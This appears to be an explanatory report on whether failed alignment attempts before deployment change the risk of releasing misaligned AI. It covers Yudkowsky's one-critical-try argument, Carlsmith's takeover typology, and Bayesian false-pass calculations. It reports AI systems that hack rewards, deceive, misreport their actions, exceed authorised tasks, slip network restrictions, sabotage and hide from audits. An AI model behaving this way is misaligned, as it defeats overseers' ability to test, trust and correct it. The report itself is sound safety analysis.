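# Does the number of failed alignment attempts before deployment affect the odds of surviving misaligned AI?

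## What counts as a failed attempt

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. A system that tends to behave otherwise is misaligned. Misalignment is more worrying in more capable systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans if they had the wrong objectives. Developers therefore test a new system before they release it. If the tests reveal misalignment, they can discard or repair the system and try again. Does having more of these attempts make a catastrophe less likely?

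Failed attempts before deployment can raise or lower the odds of surviving misaligned AI. After a failure, the developer can try again and has probably learned something. But the tests are imperfect, so every extra attempt adds to the risk that a bad system passes. A long run of failures may also mean that the developer's methods do not work, which is some reason to doubt the system that finally passes. And if a system is powerful enough, its failure might leave nobody able to try again. Suppose one company releases the first system it trained, and another releases its twentieth after nineteen failures on the same tests. Which system is safer depends on why the nineteen failed and what the company changed after each failure.

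### Alignment, training and tests

Definitions of misalignment vary in breadth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, counts a system as misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the system must "knowingly" cause harm against its developers' intent. This definition includes any cause that lies in the system or its training, but not causes in its surroundings. For example, if a chatbot jokes about death because nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, that counts as a mistake rather than misalignment. The focus on causes inside the system is useful for counting failed attempts, because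 retraining can't supply information that the system was never given about a user's situation. Here, a misaligned system is one whose training has left it with a propensity to act against what its developers intend.

An AI system can become misaligned without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The feedback only imperfectly captured what the researchers wanted. In another experiment, researchers gave an agent a suitable goal, collecting a coin, but it learned the wrong behavior. The coin always sat in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

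Developers build a modern AI model in two main stages. In pretraining, they train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for weeks or months. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further, on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, until it behaves like a useful assistant. Most alignment work happens in fine-tuning, so a developer whose model turns out badly can often go back to the base model instead of repeating pretraining.

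An alignment test measures a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had GPT-5, two released Claude models and a pre-release version of a third play a research assistant inside an AI company. The assistant received tasks such as producing training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, that model was the assistant itself. Another AI model played the user, faked the output of the assistant's tools, and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. In every scenario, the assistant could sabotage the work by doing it badly.

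The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but when people read a sample of these, they found only false alarms.

An alignment audit combines several such tests, often with tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. For example, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 covered reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task), the ability to commit sabotage, and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested).

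### The loop from training to release

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, sets out the whole procedure in seven steps. The title refers to the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay is about AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields. Bowman assumes that developers will not understand alignment well enough in time to get it right by theory, so he argues that they should get good at noticing when they have got it wrong.

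The developer starts from a pretrained base model (step 1) and fine-tunes it into a helpful, harmless and honest agent (step 2). At several points during fine-tuning, auditors examine the model using many methods in parallel (step 3). If they find a warning sign, the team looks for a quick, approximate explanation, for example by reading training logs or comparing versions of the model from different stages of training (step 4). It then rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes what seems to be at fault, and trains again (step 5). The team repeats this until, as best it can tell, the system is well aligned. If the system keeps failing in consistent ways, the team should change plans and try to explain why alignment does not look tractable (step 6). Once the system appears well aligned, the developer deploys it for its own research and for customers, and keeps monitoring it, returning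 to step 4 if there is a substantial warning sign (step 7).

An *attempt* is one training or retraining of an AI system, meant to produce an aligned system, followed by tests. A *failed attempt* is one in which the tests flag the system as misaligned, so the developer discards or repairs it. A *false pass* is a misaligned system that passes the tests. The *allowance* is the number of attempts a developer can make before it must deploy or stop. *Deployment* means putting a system to real use, inside or outside the company. Internal use counts because a research assistant like the one Souly and colleagues simulated could spoil a company's safety work even if no customer ever used it.

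Audits happen both during and after fine-tuning, so it can be unclear where one attempt ends and the next begins. If a warning sign leads the developer to change the training, the old attempt has failed and a new one has begun.

Bowman has described one real example of the loop. Testing revealed a fault that persisted through fairly substantial safety training. A colleague then pointed out that the team seemed to have left out a set of training data it had prepared in advance, called "sysprompt_harmful". The cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file. This counts as a failed attempt by any definition, but it provides almost no evidence about how hard alignment is.

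Whether a model passes depends on the developer's judgment. Partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed reward hacking on programming tasks. Anthropic reduced the problem by changing its fine-tuning, and judged the model worth releasing on balance although it still took shortcuts. A stricter developer might have recorded another failure. Bowman concedes that behavioural tests don't clearly distinguish an error from a deliberate pattern, and that how far to investigate a warning sign will depend partly on what competitors are doing. Counts of failed attempts from two companies are therefore hard to compare, because the company with the higher count may have worse methods or more demanding tests. Some of the recorded failures may even be aligned systems that a test flagged by mistake.

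### What people mean by "tries"

People who argue about how many tries humanity gets at alignment often count different things. For example, a company might have trained and rejected three candidates for its next model, have time and money for two more, and expect to release eight further generations after that. Someone could count its tries as three, two or eight.

The three past failures are evidence about the company's methods and tests, and a source of lessons if the company investigated them. The company need not use its two remaining attempts (out of an allowance of five), but having them reduces the pressure to release a doubtful candidate. Having more future releases, eight in this case, is worse, other things being equal, because each one could end in disaster. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith 2024) illustrates this with bottled water: someone who never wants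 an upset stomach from it needs every bottle to be fine, including the first. "We will get many tries" is therefore reassuring if it refers to attempts before release, but worrying if it refers to releases.

Failed attempts also differ in how much harm they do. The least harmful is usually a candidate model that never leaves the company. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness" in difficult tasks, and OpenAI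 faced a choice between persistence and staying within bounds. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

A candidate kept inside the company can still do harm. Mint also reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to work offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

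A weaker system that a company releases and then corrects does more harm than a rejected candidate, because its fault reaches users first. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Its developer could still change it. Carlsmith stresses that people can still learn from failures short of an existential catastrophe, including catching an AI system trying to take over. Rejected candidates and corrected releases are both *survivable attempts*, since people can try again after the failure. A *critical attempt*, or "critical try" in the literature, is one whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

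### A patched system and an undetected one

Suppose a company releases a system, discovers six weeks later that it misreports its own work, and issues a fix. Bowman's loop handles this discovery like any other warning sign. But if the system was already misaligned when it passed the tests, the original attempt was a false pass, and counting it among the failures the company caught before release would make the tests look better than they were. If the fix involves retraining, the retraining is a new attempt and needs its own tests.

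Developers often fix a problem without changing the model. A finished AI system consists of a model plus other software, which may include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Carlsmith's 2021 report calls a system "practically aligned" if it does not misbehave on the inputs it in fact receives, while full alignment requires good behaviour across a far wider range of possible inputs. A filter can make a system practically aligned by keeping troublesome inputs away from an unchanged model. Adding one is worthwhile, but it is not another attempt in the sense defined above because nobody has retrained the model. The benefit also lasts only as long as the filter works.

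Companies also fine-tune released systems for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as keeping their facts current. These updates can still change how a model behaves, so each one counts as another future release that must not fail. Open-weight models can't be dependably patched after release, because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can recall the copies.

A misaligned system that passes every test is harder to deal with because it doesn't appear in the record of failed attempts. A company whose tests detect nothing has the same record as a company whose systems are all aligned. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model with a propensity for sabotage, since it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger. Their figures on evaluation awareness make this a real concern. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might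 be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and in 36.3% when it reasoned first; for the pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the shares were 12.7% and 17.1%. On everyday programming tasks, the best model could tell the team's simulation from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. If the trigger never occurs in real use, such a system is practically aligned by luck, and its developer can't know that at release.

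False passes can be counted only if they surface after release or if researchers planted the misalignment themselves. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and measured how often an automated investigator found the behaviour. Its success varied greatly with how they had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made models harder to audit. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a related test from January 2026, "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", but that result is limited to overt sabotage. A false pass rate from planted cases covers only the kinds of misalignment that researchers thought to plant, and a system that became misaligned by accident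 may be easier or harder to catch.

Developers partly acknowledge the gap. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 treats the alignment assessment's findings as one claim and the model's inability to undermine that assessment as a separate claim, which needs its own support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 records "no new concerning alignment properties", which is a pass. How reassuring that is depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to get the same result.

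## The argument that only one attempt is decisive

A company that releases a misaligned chatbot can usually withdraw it, retrain it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if a capable enough system passed its safety checks while misaligned, even once, it would kill everyone. If he is right, a developer's earlier failures matter only to the extent that they help it align that system, and he expects them to help far too little.

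Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022 as point 3 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be fatal. He expanded it in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, or AI much more capable than humans, and "oneshotness" is his word for having only one chance. A "curse" is his term for a feature that makes a project more vulnerable to Murphy's law, the saying that whatever can go wrong will.

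### The four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. At some point there will be an AI system that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned, people won't get another attempt.
3. Developers therefore have to infer that it is safe from experiments on systems that couldn't kill everyone.
4. That inference is unreliable.

Yudkowsky's 2022 list gives several examples of a system dangerous enough to make an attempt critical. One could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. Another could manipulate the people who exchange messages with it. A critical attempt could therefore start before release, while a company was still training or testing the system, and a test might flag the system too late.

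The argument is meant to apply even to a lenient standard of alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out some world-changing engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks alignment is possible. If people could go back four years every time an AGI destroyed everything, he expects they would find out within a century which ideas work. He attributes most of the danger to the lack of retries, although he thinks a tight deadline would be a grave threat even with unlimited safe retries.

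Yudkowsky gives two main reasons for distrusting the inference from weaker systems. The first is that a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it can't defeat humanity, so it has no reason to try, whatever its goals. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The borrower may repay the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing. The second reason is that some faults may not exist yet in weaker systems. His example in the 2022 list is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this fault first appears at a typical point, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after it, when good behaviour in tests has become less informative.

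Someone could accept that a lethal system is coming, and that nobody can safely test it at full strength, and still expect to survive. Suppose developers could judge such a system from weaker ones with 99% reliability. They would still have only one attempt, but the risk of catastrophe would be 1%. With 50% reliability, the risk would be 50%. So the argument's conclusion depends mostly on how unreliable judgments from weaker systems are, and Yudkowsky supports his pessimism about that partly with history.

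### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky concludes from the loss of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander that a repair mechanism doesn't remove the underlying problem of a system being out of reach, because the mechanism can break too. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected something to go wrong eventually, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no more updates, and NASA never regained contact. AI developers rely on retraining, monitoring and shutdown, and a fault in those could leave them just as unable to fix their system.

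But Viking 1 was inaccessible because of distance, whereas engineers can walk into a data centre. An AI system would be out of their reach only if it had already escaped or found a way to stop them, and Viking 1 doesn't help show that it could do either. The mistake was also ordinary. A commenter on the essay asked why tests on a replica on Earth hadn't caught it, and another replied that the engineers were short of time, since a completely flat battery would have killed the lander anyway.

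Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines during 11 months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. Yudkowsky grants that the mission would have failed sooner without these advantages, but argues that they weren't enough because no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months. He adds that AI researchers understand their models much less well than NASA understood gases and valves.

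One lost probe doesn't show how often first missions fail. Carlsmith's counterexample is the moon landing, which people got right the first time by practising in similar conditions where less was at stake. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a former aerospace engineer recalled that about half of the cubesats (small satellites) launched up to around 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The engineer gave a smart, well-funded but naive team about a 0.3% chance of landing a probe on its first try. These figures are rough, but the gap between them shows how much the odds of first-try success depend on which kind of space mission one thinks AI resembles.

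The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. French planners thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 Germany came through faster than that, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate ruin, a failure so complete that the loser can't apply the lesson. It also shows that experience can mislead, since the First World War had left the French confident in wrong beliefs.

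He also uses the case to answer people who say that we will get many tries at alignment. France had many chances to win individual battles, and it had tried fortifications, military reforms and advance plans, but together these made up one attempt to defend the country. Similarly, a company can make many attempts at designing a good shoe, but it gets only one attempt at being a successful shoe company, which ends when the money runs out. Counted this way, twenty rejected models and the safety methods built on them are parts of a single attempt to survive superintelligence.

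A commenter named Steve pointed out an important flaw in the analogy between war and AI. Both sides in a war have only one chance, and one of them often succeeds. Germany's plan was also a single attempt, and it worked. If we knew only that a project allowed no second chance, we might give it even odds. Steve mostly shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, but he bases it on how hard alignment is and the difference between safe tests and the real situation.

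Other commenters asked whether a misaligned AI would also get only one chance to take over, and so face the same difficulty as the people trying to align it. Several replied that an AI whose first plan failed unnoticed could try another, and that one whose plan was noticed might already have copied itself elsewhere. How many chances it gets therefore depends on how well people can detect and contain it.

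The historical account is also disputed. One commenter, relying on military historians, wrote that France built the Maginot Line to push any German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and that the line succeeded in this. Yudkowsky replied that war games had revealed the danger in the Ardennes, that the high command had dismissed it, and that this was enough to lose the war. Even on his account, France had allies who could liberate it four years later, but humanity has no such allies.

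### No second chance and no precedent

An attempt is critical if its failure would be irretrievable. It is novel if it resembles little that came before. The argument needs an attempt to be both, but a project can have either property without the other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew the distinction in the comments on the 2026 essay. He calls a try "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable, and "first" to the degree that it differs from earlier tries in ways that matter. Flying astronauts to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is critical for the crew but barely a first. An uncrewed launch of a new rocket's first prototype is a first but not critical, because the engineers can build another if it explodes.

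*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise in which participants have to place a cup on the floor so that a metal ball, rolled down a toy ramp, lands in it. They get only one full run, but beforehand they may measure anything they like, roll the ball and catch it at the bottom of the ramp, or throw it through the air. They can therefore rehearse each part of the run under nearly the same conditions, which isn't possible with a system that would behave differently once it had the power to win.

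Yudkowsky's term "oneshotness" can blur the difference between a failure being irretrievable and earlier evidence being a poor guide. In the strict sense, it means only irretrievability. A commenter asked whether he distinguished superintelligence from an approaching asteroid because evidence gathered beforehand would be such a poor guide to superintelligence. He recast the question as one about war and answered no. France had only one try at defending itself, he said, because a defeated country doesn't get another, not because war changes so fast.

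Another commenter, Matthew, objected that every extinction risk is irreversible, so calling AI a one-shot problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. He also asked what would count as the first try. He argued that if deflecting a small asteroid counts as a try at deflecting a large one, then GPT-2 in 2019 could count as our first try at surviving AI. The most useful answer was that a try is critical when the attempt itself prevents later ones. If a mission to deflect an asteroid misses, people can launch another if there is time before the asteroid arrives, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would itself stop its makers from building a better one.

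Rejected candidates can make a later attempt less novel if they resemble it closely enough, but they don't make it less critical. Kokotajlo treats reducing novelty and reducing criticality as separate tasks. Very realistic tests, combined with ways to stop a model from recognising them, would make a dangerous deployment less novel. Monitoring and layers of redundancy would make it less critical, because people could survive a failure. He also suggests paying AI systems so that they have less reason to rebel.

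A commenter who puts much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, similarly argued that if researchers can see a model going wrong early enough, they can turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Someone replied that the company would carry on regardless, because a competitor would otherwise catch up. Catching a bad system helps only if the developer uses the extra attempt this allows.

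Kokotajlo expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor. If there were only one critical attempt, and the usual optimism were the only other problem, he would put the chance of success at about two thirds. With two independent attempts of this kind, the chance that both succeed is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the chance of at least one failure is about 56%. He thinks secrecy, poor understanding of AI and competition between companies make the odds much worse, and he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies follow their current plans. He says he has no good method for calculating his estimates.

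Yudkowsky thinks the series could end. He wrote in a reply in the thread that above some level of capability, an AI could easily align its successor. He would also count it as a victory if a data centre full of AI geniuses could stabilise the world and was smart enough to notice that it couldn't align the next system.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to the 2022 list soon after it appeared. He agreed with much of it, but said Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expected to learn a lot from such experiments. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, commented that Yudkowsky's framing played down trial and error with non-critical tries. For example,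 AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to find out what works.

Yudkowsky's defenders say that this misses the point. In the 2026 thread, one of them imagined an artist who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, and whose friend accuses her of playing down the importance of income. She knows that income helps, but is asking whether she will have enough. Similarly, Yudkowsky never denied that experiments teach researchers something. He wrote in point 3 of the 2022 list that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and in his account of Mars Observer he credits earlier missions for how far the probe got.

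The defence answers the accusation that Yudkowsky thinks nothing can be learned, but it doesn't show that researchers will learn too little. As one commenter put it, the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from survivable attempts holds for a critical one, and the 2026 essay contains no argument that could settle this. Yudkowsky does argue that the step to a superintelligence will change more than the step from NASA's test chambers to space did, and he regards the opposite view as obviously foolish. That comparison makes his pessimism plausible, but it gives no figure for how often lessons carry over.

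Marks reiterated in the thread that he thinks each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and he accepts that there will be critical tries. But he thinks people can change the overall probability substantially by preparing with weaker AI systems. They can study alignment in those systems, make the world harder to attack, and get as much useful research out of them as possible. How much this helps depends on how long the weaker systems last, how well people use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He expects only a finite number of such rounds before either a catastrophe or a successful handover to AI systems that can manage the rest. He complained that Yudkowsky often describes ways such preparation can fail but rarely answers the best reasons for expecting it to work.

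Steve, arguing for pessimism, said that if you fear a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, testing one a tenth as large and then one a fifth as large doesn't make you safer. Gradual progress helps only if something in the earlier steps reduces the danger of the later ones. A commenter who draws on forecasting research disagreed, arguing that almost nothing is completely unlike what came before, so anyone who says that one future step will be crucially different has to argue for it. Both are right about what the other has to show, so the dispute depends on evidence about whether lessons from earlier steps carry over to later ones, which differs from one kind of fault to another.

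### Has the position shifted?

Some critics in the thread accused Yudkowsky of a "motte and bailey", which means defending a modest claim when challenged and advancing a bolder one otherwise. They argued that the 2026 essay shows AI alignment could be extremely hard, but that his actual position is that people are almost certain to fail. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had suspected for about two decades that alignment would be difficult, had spent much of that time checking, and had given his reasons elsewhere. The defender added that the essay was only about irretrievability.

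One commenter checked whether the critics had misrepresented the 2022 list. Point 3 allows for learning from weaker systems, but other parts of the list are extremely negative about the value of those lessons. The commenter therefore called Christiano's version a mild exaggeration, or "25% strawman", and judged Marks's summary accurate. Carlsmith had presented his remark about learning from non-existential failures as a clarification, so the commenter didn't count it as a misreading either.

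In a related dispute about mathematics, Yudkowsky denies ever having said that people must get alignment right by pure theory. When someone cited a statement from MIRI's website in 2021 that seemed to support this view, he replied that he hadn't written it, that it expressed a true idea in the wrong way, and that he would have asked for its removal if it had still been there.

The core claim about the first critical try is the same in both texts, so the charge that Yudkowsky has retreated from it is mistaken. But the 2022 list combined it with strong claims about how badly lessons from earlier attempts carry over, and the 2026 essay mostly leaves those claims to the list. A reader convinced by the essay alone should conclude that there may be only one chance and that it could easily go wrong. The conclusion that failure is near-certain requires the rest of the list. Oliver Habryka, who defended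 Yudkowsky in the thread, pointed out that critics can now quote the essay against Yudkowsky if he ever claims that nothing can be learned before the critical try.

### Does a critical attempt have to come?

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith examines the premise that a lethal system will exist. He looks for the point when AI systems first gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, human survival depends on what the AI systems choose to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, because one system might hold this power alone or several might hold it together.

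| Kind of advantage | What would disempower humans | How hard it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over, without help from other AI agents | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents, able to coordinate, does so and tries to take over | Harder, because people may need AI agents to restrain one another |
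| Short-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Hardest, because cutting off communication between them doesn't prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | A set of agents all seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and respond |

Yudkowsky's 2022 examples are mostly unilateral. Carlsmith thinks a unilateral critical attempt might never come, and that people should try to prevent one. If power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, a company that released one misaligned agent would have made a serious but survivable mistake. Its false pass would become a failure that others could learn from. However, Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they pursue the same goals in the world, so a million copies of one widely used model might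 still be a unilateral threat.

People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an AI whose work they can't follow. These AIs might then be able to take over together. Carlsmith thinks it likely that some set of AI agents will eventually be able to do so if development continues unabated. People could delay this by making more use of human-checked tools and non-agentic AI systems, or by keeping AI agents from communicating in secret, though he doubts that preventing secret communication would work for long against highly superintelligent agents.

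Yudkowsky rejects the hope that several superintelligences would hold one another in check. He expects them to negotiate a deal that benefits all of them and leaves humans out. Even if such a balance were possible, he says, setting it up would itself be a critical attempt, because nobody could try again if it failed. Carlsmith agrees with him on this last point, but they differ on how much people can do to prevent or postpone such attempts.

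Agents can fail together without any deal between them. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's bid for power might encourage the rest to join in. If two agents break free six months apart, people may have contained the first before the second moves, but a gap of a few days may be too short. Similarity between companies is dangerous because it makes such joint failures more likely. If ten companies each reject several candidates using the same tests, their final systems may all share the fault that the tests miss, however many candidates the companies rejected in total.

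Carlsmith adds that an advantage is rarely all or nothing. Successive AI systems may have better and better odds of taking over, with no clear moment at which the critical attempt begins. Even if there is such a moment, people needn't lose, since an AI that could take over might not want to. For example, the training methods in use might not tend to produce AI systems that scheme for power.

A reply to Carlsmith proposed a broader test, under which an attempt is critical if people are unlikely to stop the process once it has started, even if it is going badly, because they can't or won't. The AI Futures Project has run war games in which this happened. Kokotajlo reports that in several of them, the AI systems warned company chiefs that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chiefs overruled them, saying that their rivals would otherwise get there first.

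## How the number of attempts changes the odds

Yudkowsky and his critics mostly argue about the attempt that nobody could repeat. Before that attempt, or any less dangerous release, a developer may train and reject several candidates. How much these extra attempts help depends partly on how often training produces an aligned system, how often the tests are wrong, and what the developer does if every candidate fails.

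### A perfect test

Suppose first that the tests never make mistakes. Let p be the base rate, the chance that an attempt yields an aligned system before anyone has tested it. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a base rate of 10%, the developer has a 41% chance of success within five attempts, 65% within ten and 88% within twenty. It needs ten attempts on average, but 44 to be 99% sure of success. If the base rate is only 1%, ten attempts give it less than a 10% chance.

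If misaligned systems can't pass the test, each extra attempt helps. The developer may run out of attempts with nothing fit to release, but it will know that. Real tests sometimes pass misaligned systems, so each extra attempt also adds a chance that one will pass.

### MacDermott's example

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) describes a developer with a list of mostly bad ideas for training aligned AI. A system trained with a random idea has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned systems pass and 10% of misaligned systems pass (the false pass rate). The developer runs the test only after training. If a system fails, the developer throws it away and trains another with a new random idea, until one passes. How likely is the system that passes to be aligned?

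Out of 1,000 attempts, about 100 would produce an aligned system, and 90 of those systems would pass. The other 900 would produce a misaligned system, and 90 of those would pass too. Of the 180 systems that pass, 90 are aligned, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before the test, the odds that a system is aligned are 1 to 9. An aligned system is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the likelihood ratio is 9. A pass multiplies the odds by this ratio, making them 9 to 9, or even.

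The number of earlier failures doesn't change the odds that a system that passes is aligned. Let a be the share of aligned systems that pass and b the share of misaligned systems that pass. An attempt then passes with probability q = pa + (1 − p)b, which is 18% here. The chance that k attempts fail and the next produces an aligned system that passes is (1 − q)^k × pa, and the chance that k attempts fail and the next produces any system that passes is (1 − q)^k × q. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that the passing system is aligned, which is pa/q = 0.09/0.18, or 50%, whatever the value of k. On these assumptions, a company that releases its twentieth system after nineteen failures takes the same risk as one whose first system passed.

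This holds only for resampling, in which the developer discards a failed system and doesn't train on the test result. If the developer trained against the test instead, MacDermott thinks a passing system would probably be aligned only 10% of the time, because the training might just teach misaligned systems to pass.

More resampling doesn't make a pass more trustworthy either. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write many solutions to each programming problem, used a short set of automatic checks to decide which solutions passed, and then tested those with a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more false passes. Because resampling couldn't remove these, some weak models with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than a stronger model answering once. *Examining False Positives under Inference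 Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Accuracy generally rose with more attempts, whether a program or a person marked the solutions, but the program kept accepting solutions that the person rejected.

To get above 50%, the developer in the example needs better ideas or better tests. If it adds a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests make mistakes independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 81 and a system that passes both is aligned with probability 90%. But only 9% of attempts pass both tests, so the developer needs about eleven attempts on average instead of between five and six. A large allowance of attempts lets the developer use stricter tests and still expect a system to pass.

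MacDermott concedes that the real numbers could be much worse than those in his example. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass the test as misaligned ones, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. If both kinds are equally likely to pass, the test is useless, even when repeated. A test can even favour misaligned systems, and selecting with it would then be worse than releasing the first system trained. For example, if systems have to report their own mistakes, an honest system that admits a few might fail while a dishonest one that admits none passes.

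### When the attempts run out

The calculation so far assumes that the developer keeps trying until an attempt passes. A real developer can make only a limited number of attempts. Whether a higher limit makes a misaligned release more or less likely depends on what the developer does if none of them pass.

The figures below are this report's own calculations from MacDermott's numbers. They assume that attempts are independent, the test stays the same and the developer releases the first system to pass. If no system passes, the developer either deploys the last one anyway or stops.

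| Allowance | Chance that no system passes | Chance of deploying a misaligned system, if the developer deploys the last one anyway | Chance of deploying a misaligned system, if the developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 68% | 31% |
| 10 | 14% | 57% | 43% |
| 20 | 2% | 51% | 49% |

If a developer stops when all N attempts fail, its chance of deploying a misaligned system is the chance that some attempt passes, 1 − (1 − q)^N, multiplied by the chance that a passing system is misaligned, (1 − p)b/q. Deploying the last system anyway adds the chance that every attempt fails and the last system is misaligned, (1 − q)^(N − 1) × (1 − p)(1 − b).

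Allowing more attempts makes the first developer safer and the second more dangerous, because when attempts run out the first releases a system that failed the test and the second releases nothing. A system that fails is misaligned with probability 99%, and one that passes is misaligned with probability 50%. An extra attempt that produces a passing system therefore cuts the first developer's risk from 99% to 50% and raises the second's from zero to 50%. With enough attempts, some system almost always passes, and both developers' risk ends up near 50%.

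The developer that stops is safer for any number of allowed attempts, but when few are allowed, this is mainly because it rarely releases anything. Its chance of deploying an aligned system rises from 9% with one attempt to 49% with twenty, and its chance of deploying a misaligned one rises proportionally. The calculation also assumes that stopping is harmless, but it might not be if a less careful competitor then released its own system.

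People may not know in advance whether a developer would release a system that it had rejected. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests, while Anthropic released Claude 3.7 although it still took shortcuts. Suppose every attempt so far has failed, and the developer would release its latest rejected system with probability d if it had no more attempts. One more attempt reduces the risk if d is above about 51%, and increases it if d is lower. This threshold is the chance that a passing system is misaligned (50%) divided by the chance that a failed one is (99%). Whether giving companies more time for retraining reduces the risk therefore depends on how likely they would be to release a rejected system without that time.

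### Are these error rates realistic?

MacDermott made up his numbers for illustration, but AuditBench offers a rough check on the 10% false pass rate because all of its models had planted behaviours. AuditBench counted an audit as a success if any of the automated investigator's ten final guesses was right. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue.

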